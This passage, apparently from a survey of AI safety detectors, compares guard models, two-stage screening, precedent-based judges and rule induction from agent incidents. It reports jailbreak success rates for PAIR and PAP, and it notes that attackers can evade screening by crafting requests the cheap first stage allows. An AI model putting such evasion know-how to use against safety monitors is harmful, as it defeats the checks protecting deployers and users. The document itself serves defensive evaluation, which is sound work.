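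Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG) tries to keep these benefits without writing the reasoning out. A language model normally turns its hidden state into a word and adds that word to the text it works from. LPG instead uses an adjusted copy of the hidden state as its next input, without producing a word. It uses four of these steps to work out the user's intent and six to work out which rules apply. It then writes only its verdict and the numbers of any broken rules.

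Li and colleagues trained LPG to imitate a teacher model that reasons in words. LPG's hidden states have to match the teacher's at the point where the verdict begins, and its internal steps have to contain enough information to reconstruct a short summary of the teacher's reasoning. Without the hidden-state matching, accuracy on GuardSet-X fell by nearly 20 points.

LPG was 11 times faster than Qwen3-4B with written reasoning, but the accuracy comparison favors LPG because its training data included examples from both benchmarks. To measure what the internal steps contributed, Li and colleagues trained a version without them. It scored 68.14% on the altered DynaBench, compared with 72.19% for LPG and about 73.1% for a version that wrote out its reasoning and took nearly five times as long. LPG beat Qwen3-4B's direct answers by 9 points on this test, so roughly 5 of those points came from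 training and 4 from the internal steps. On PolicyGuardBench, which LPG was not trained on, its F1 was 77.9%, hardly better than the 77.0% of a smaller DynaGuard model.

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, LPG almost always failed the crossed-rules test, while a general model usually passed when it reasoned in words. LPG's ten internal steps may be enough to apply policies like those in its training data, but not to follow a rule that reverses the usual verdict.

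### Screening in two stages

Another way to save time is to use the reasoner only on suspicious requests. Suppose an agent service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. A fast first stage flags 95% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. It passes these 50,900 requests (950 harmful and 49,950 harmless) to the reasoner and allows the rest.

The reasoner flags 90% of the harmful requests it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, producing 855 correct alarms and about 500 false ones. Without the first stage, it would raise 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. The first stage eliminates 45 correct alarms but raises precision from 8% to 63%.

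The table also includes a looser first stage, which flags 99% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones. The delays assume that the first stage takes 40 milliseconds, about as long as Reflex-Guard takes, and that the reasoner takes 8.38 seconds, as Qwen3-4B does.

| Set-up | Requests the reasoner judges | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Average delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
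| Reasoner alone | 1,000,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.38 |
| Strict first stage | 50,900 | 855 | 500 | 0.47 |
| Loose first stage | 200,790 | 891 | 1,998 | 1.72 |

The loose first stage recovers 36 of the 45 lost alarms but roughly quadruples delay and false alarms. The averages also don't show that delay differs widely between users. With the strict first stage, about 95% of requests take 40 milliseconds and the rest take more than eight seconds.

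If the first stage takes time t₁, the second takes t₂, and the first passes on a share p of requests, the average delay is t₁ + p·t₂. This is shorter than t₂ alone only if

t₁ < (1 − p) · t₂

Combining stages that have similar speeds may save little time, as in Chen's system. In a live test with 130 prompts, the word-matching stage took 39 milliseconds per prompt and passed seven uncertain prompts to Laya, which needed 29 milliseconds to receive each one and 22 to judge it. The average delay was 42 milliseconds, compared with about 51 if every prompt had gone straight to Laya.

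Chen's first stage also differs from the one in the example in that it settles every case it is confident about, whether harmful or harmless. Alone, it would have labelled 126 of the 130 prompts correctly, and with Laya the system got 129 right. The system raised no false alarms, but with only 48 harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be several percent.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations with its models for help with dangerous weapons, are a deployed example of a combined design. In the 2026 version, a light check of the model's hidden states covers every exchange, and a larger classifier examines only the suspicious ones. Anthropic can make the light check sensitive because a flag leads to a closer look instead of a refusal. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples generated from written rules about what is allowed, so the rules shape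 the verdicts through training.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

The figures of 855 and 500 depend on the assumption that the two stages err independently, so that the reasoner is as accurate on flagged requests as on all requests. This assumption has little effect on recall. The reasoner alone would miss 100 of the 1,000 harmful requests, and the first stage misses 50. Together, the two stages catch 900 if the reasoner would also miss all 50 of those requests, and 850 if it would miss none of them.

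The number of false alarms depends far more on this assumption. The reasoner alone would wrongly flag 9,990 harmless requests, and anywhere from none to all of them could be among the 49,950 that the first stage passes on. The true number is probably well above 500, because look-alikes can mislead both stages. On SafePyramid, GPT-5.5 often matched a conversation's words to a rule's words, which is close to the mistake an embedding makes. If the reasoner wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless requests it received, it would raise 4,995 false alarms and precision would fall to 15%.

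A tester should measure the reasoner's false-positive rate on harmless requests that the first stage has flagged, because the rate on ordinary requests may be much lower.

Attackers can also lower recall by writing requests that the first stage allows, since these never reach the reasoner. For example, no second stage could have corrected Reflex-Guard's misses on attacks presented as research or teaching. As a precaution, the detector can send the reasoner a random 1% of the requests that the first stage allows. In the example, this adds about 80 milliseconds to the average delay. If 1,000 attacks got past the first stage, about ten would be in the sample, and the reasoner would probably flag nine of them. That would stop few of the attacks, but it would alert the detector's owner.

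### Precedents with reasons

Stored examples can also inform the reasoner's verdict. In *AgentAuditor*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) give a language model similar past cases, with reasons, before it judges whether an agent behaved safely.

The language model describes each record of an agent's work by its setting, the type of risk and what the agent did. A program groups similar records and keeps a typical one from each group, which leaves about a tenth of the records. The model then receives each of these with its correct label and writes reasoning that leads to that label. For a new record, the program finds the eight stored records with the most similar text and selects the three whose descriptions match best. The model reads these three, with their reasoning, before giving its verdict.

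With Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as the judge, the method raised accuracy on R-Judge, a benchmark of agent records, from 81.2% to 96.1%. Individual human annotators averaged 95.7%. Luo and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the method.

| What the judge received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The new record only | 81.2 |
| An instruction to reason step by step, without stored cases | 77.8 |
| Three similar cases, without reasoning | 83.3 |
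| Three random cases, with reasoning | 82.8 |
| All stored cases, with reasoning | 72.0 |
| Three similar cases, with reasoning, but no grouping of records | 73.6 |
| Three similar cases, with reasoning, but no descriptions | 94.1 |
| The full method | 96.1 |

Similar cases without reasoning raised the judge's score by 2 points, while reasoning without cases lowered it by 3. Together they raised it by 15. Similarity mattered, because three random cases with reasoning were hardly better than no cases. The judge did worse with every stored case than with none, so more precedents aren't necessarily better.

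The comparison with the unaided judge favors AgentAuditor, because the stored cases and their labels came from the same benchmark as the test records and the unaided judge received none of them. Luo and colleagues left the stored cases out of the scoring, but the remaining records may still resemble the stored cases in style or scenario. A stricter test would take the stored cases from one benchmark and the test records from another.

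How AgentAuditor compares with trained detectors depends heavily on the underlying model. ShieldAgent, a detector trained from Qwen-2.5-7B, was right on 81.4% of R-Judge, well below AgentAuditor with Gemini. But when AgentAuditor also used Qwen-2.5-7B, its score was 75.3%, and ShieldAgent did better on four of the five test sets. ShieldAgent may have had an advantage, since some of the records in the four sets other than R-Judge came from a benchmark by ShieldAgent's developers.

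AgentAuditor with Qwen scored 88% and ShieldAgent 76% on the set in which annotators had judged borderline records leniently. AgentAuditor's stored cases had those lenient labels, while ShieldAgent had learned a fixed standard. A reasoner can therefore learn from precedents how strictly to judge, which is hard to state in a rule. Precedents with wrong labels can also mislead it, and Luo and colleagues found that such labels reduced the benefit.

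### Adding cases to written rules

AgentAuditor gives its judge only general instructions, so its results don't show what cases add to a detailed policy. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) tests this with a system that checks images against explicit safety rules. The researchers kept the rules fixed, stored six cases for each rule and retrieved three for each new image, without any extra training. The cases alone produced small gains in all four domains, of up to 2.4 points in advertising and 2.1 in construction, where verdicts more often depend on judgment beyond the rule's wording.

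Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, found larger differences in how well models refuse harmful requests. They tested each model with no safety instructions, a long list of detailed rules, or a short general rule with example cases. The table shows the percentage success rates of PAIR and PAP, two methods of disguising harmful requests.

| Model | Attack | No instructions | Long rules | Short rule and cases |
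|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | PAIR | 44.4 | 78.3 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | PAP | 19.4 | 62.3 | 55.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | PAIR | 33.6 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | PAP | 39.3 | 51.1 | 38.8 |
| Deepthought-8B | PAIR | 84.0 | 55.8 | 48.4 |
| Deepthought-8B | PAP | 48.7 | 26.9 | 19.8 |

The short rule with cases beat the long rules every time, by 3 to 12 points. Jin and colleagues suggest that a long list draws a model's attention to the harms it names and away from others. But for the smaller Llama model, attacks succeeded much more often with either kind of instruction than with none. Only Deepthought-8B, a model designed to reason before answering, clearly benefited from both. An owner who adds a policy and a request for reasoning to an ordinary model should check that this doesn't make attacks more likely to succeed.

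Jin and colleagues also trained two of the models on 500 examples of reasoning. The version with cases again resisted both attacks better than the version with long rules, by 1 to 9 points.

These results don't show how much the cases contributed, because the rules became shorter at the same time. Separating the two effects would require testing a short rule without cases and a long list of rules with them. The experiments also measured a model's own refusals, while a separate detector has to judge somebody else's request.

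ATRIUM has a separate gate that chooses between rules and cases. A language model with both in its prompt has no such gate, so a close precedent could outweigh a rule that clearly applies, as remembered animals did in Allen and Brooks's experiment. If the office detector's policy included the stored theft as a worked case, a tester should check that the detector still allows the look-alike.

Turning cases into rules would avoid some of this risk. *AgentGuard* (2026) does this for mistakes by programming agents. Each rule states when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exception, what to do instead and at which stage to check. A rule from the office theft might forbid mailing a file that contains customer data outside the company, unless a contract lets the recipient keep it. The agent would have to ask the data's owner instead, and the check would run just before the agent sends the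 file. The method merges two rules only if they govern the same decision under equivalent conditions and prescribe the same response. Each rule also links to the evidence behind it, so an owner can return to the original case when the rule's wording is unclear.

*AIR* (2026) describes a similar system that writes rules after an agent causes an incident. Its developers ran the same set of tasks three times, adding or refining rules along the way. Incidents became much rarer, and the number of rules stopped growing after the second round. Because the tasks were repeated, some of the improvement may come from rules that fit those particular incidents.
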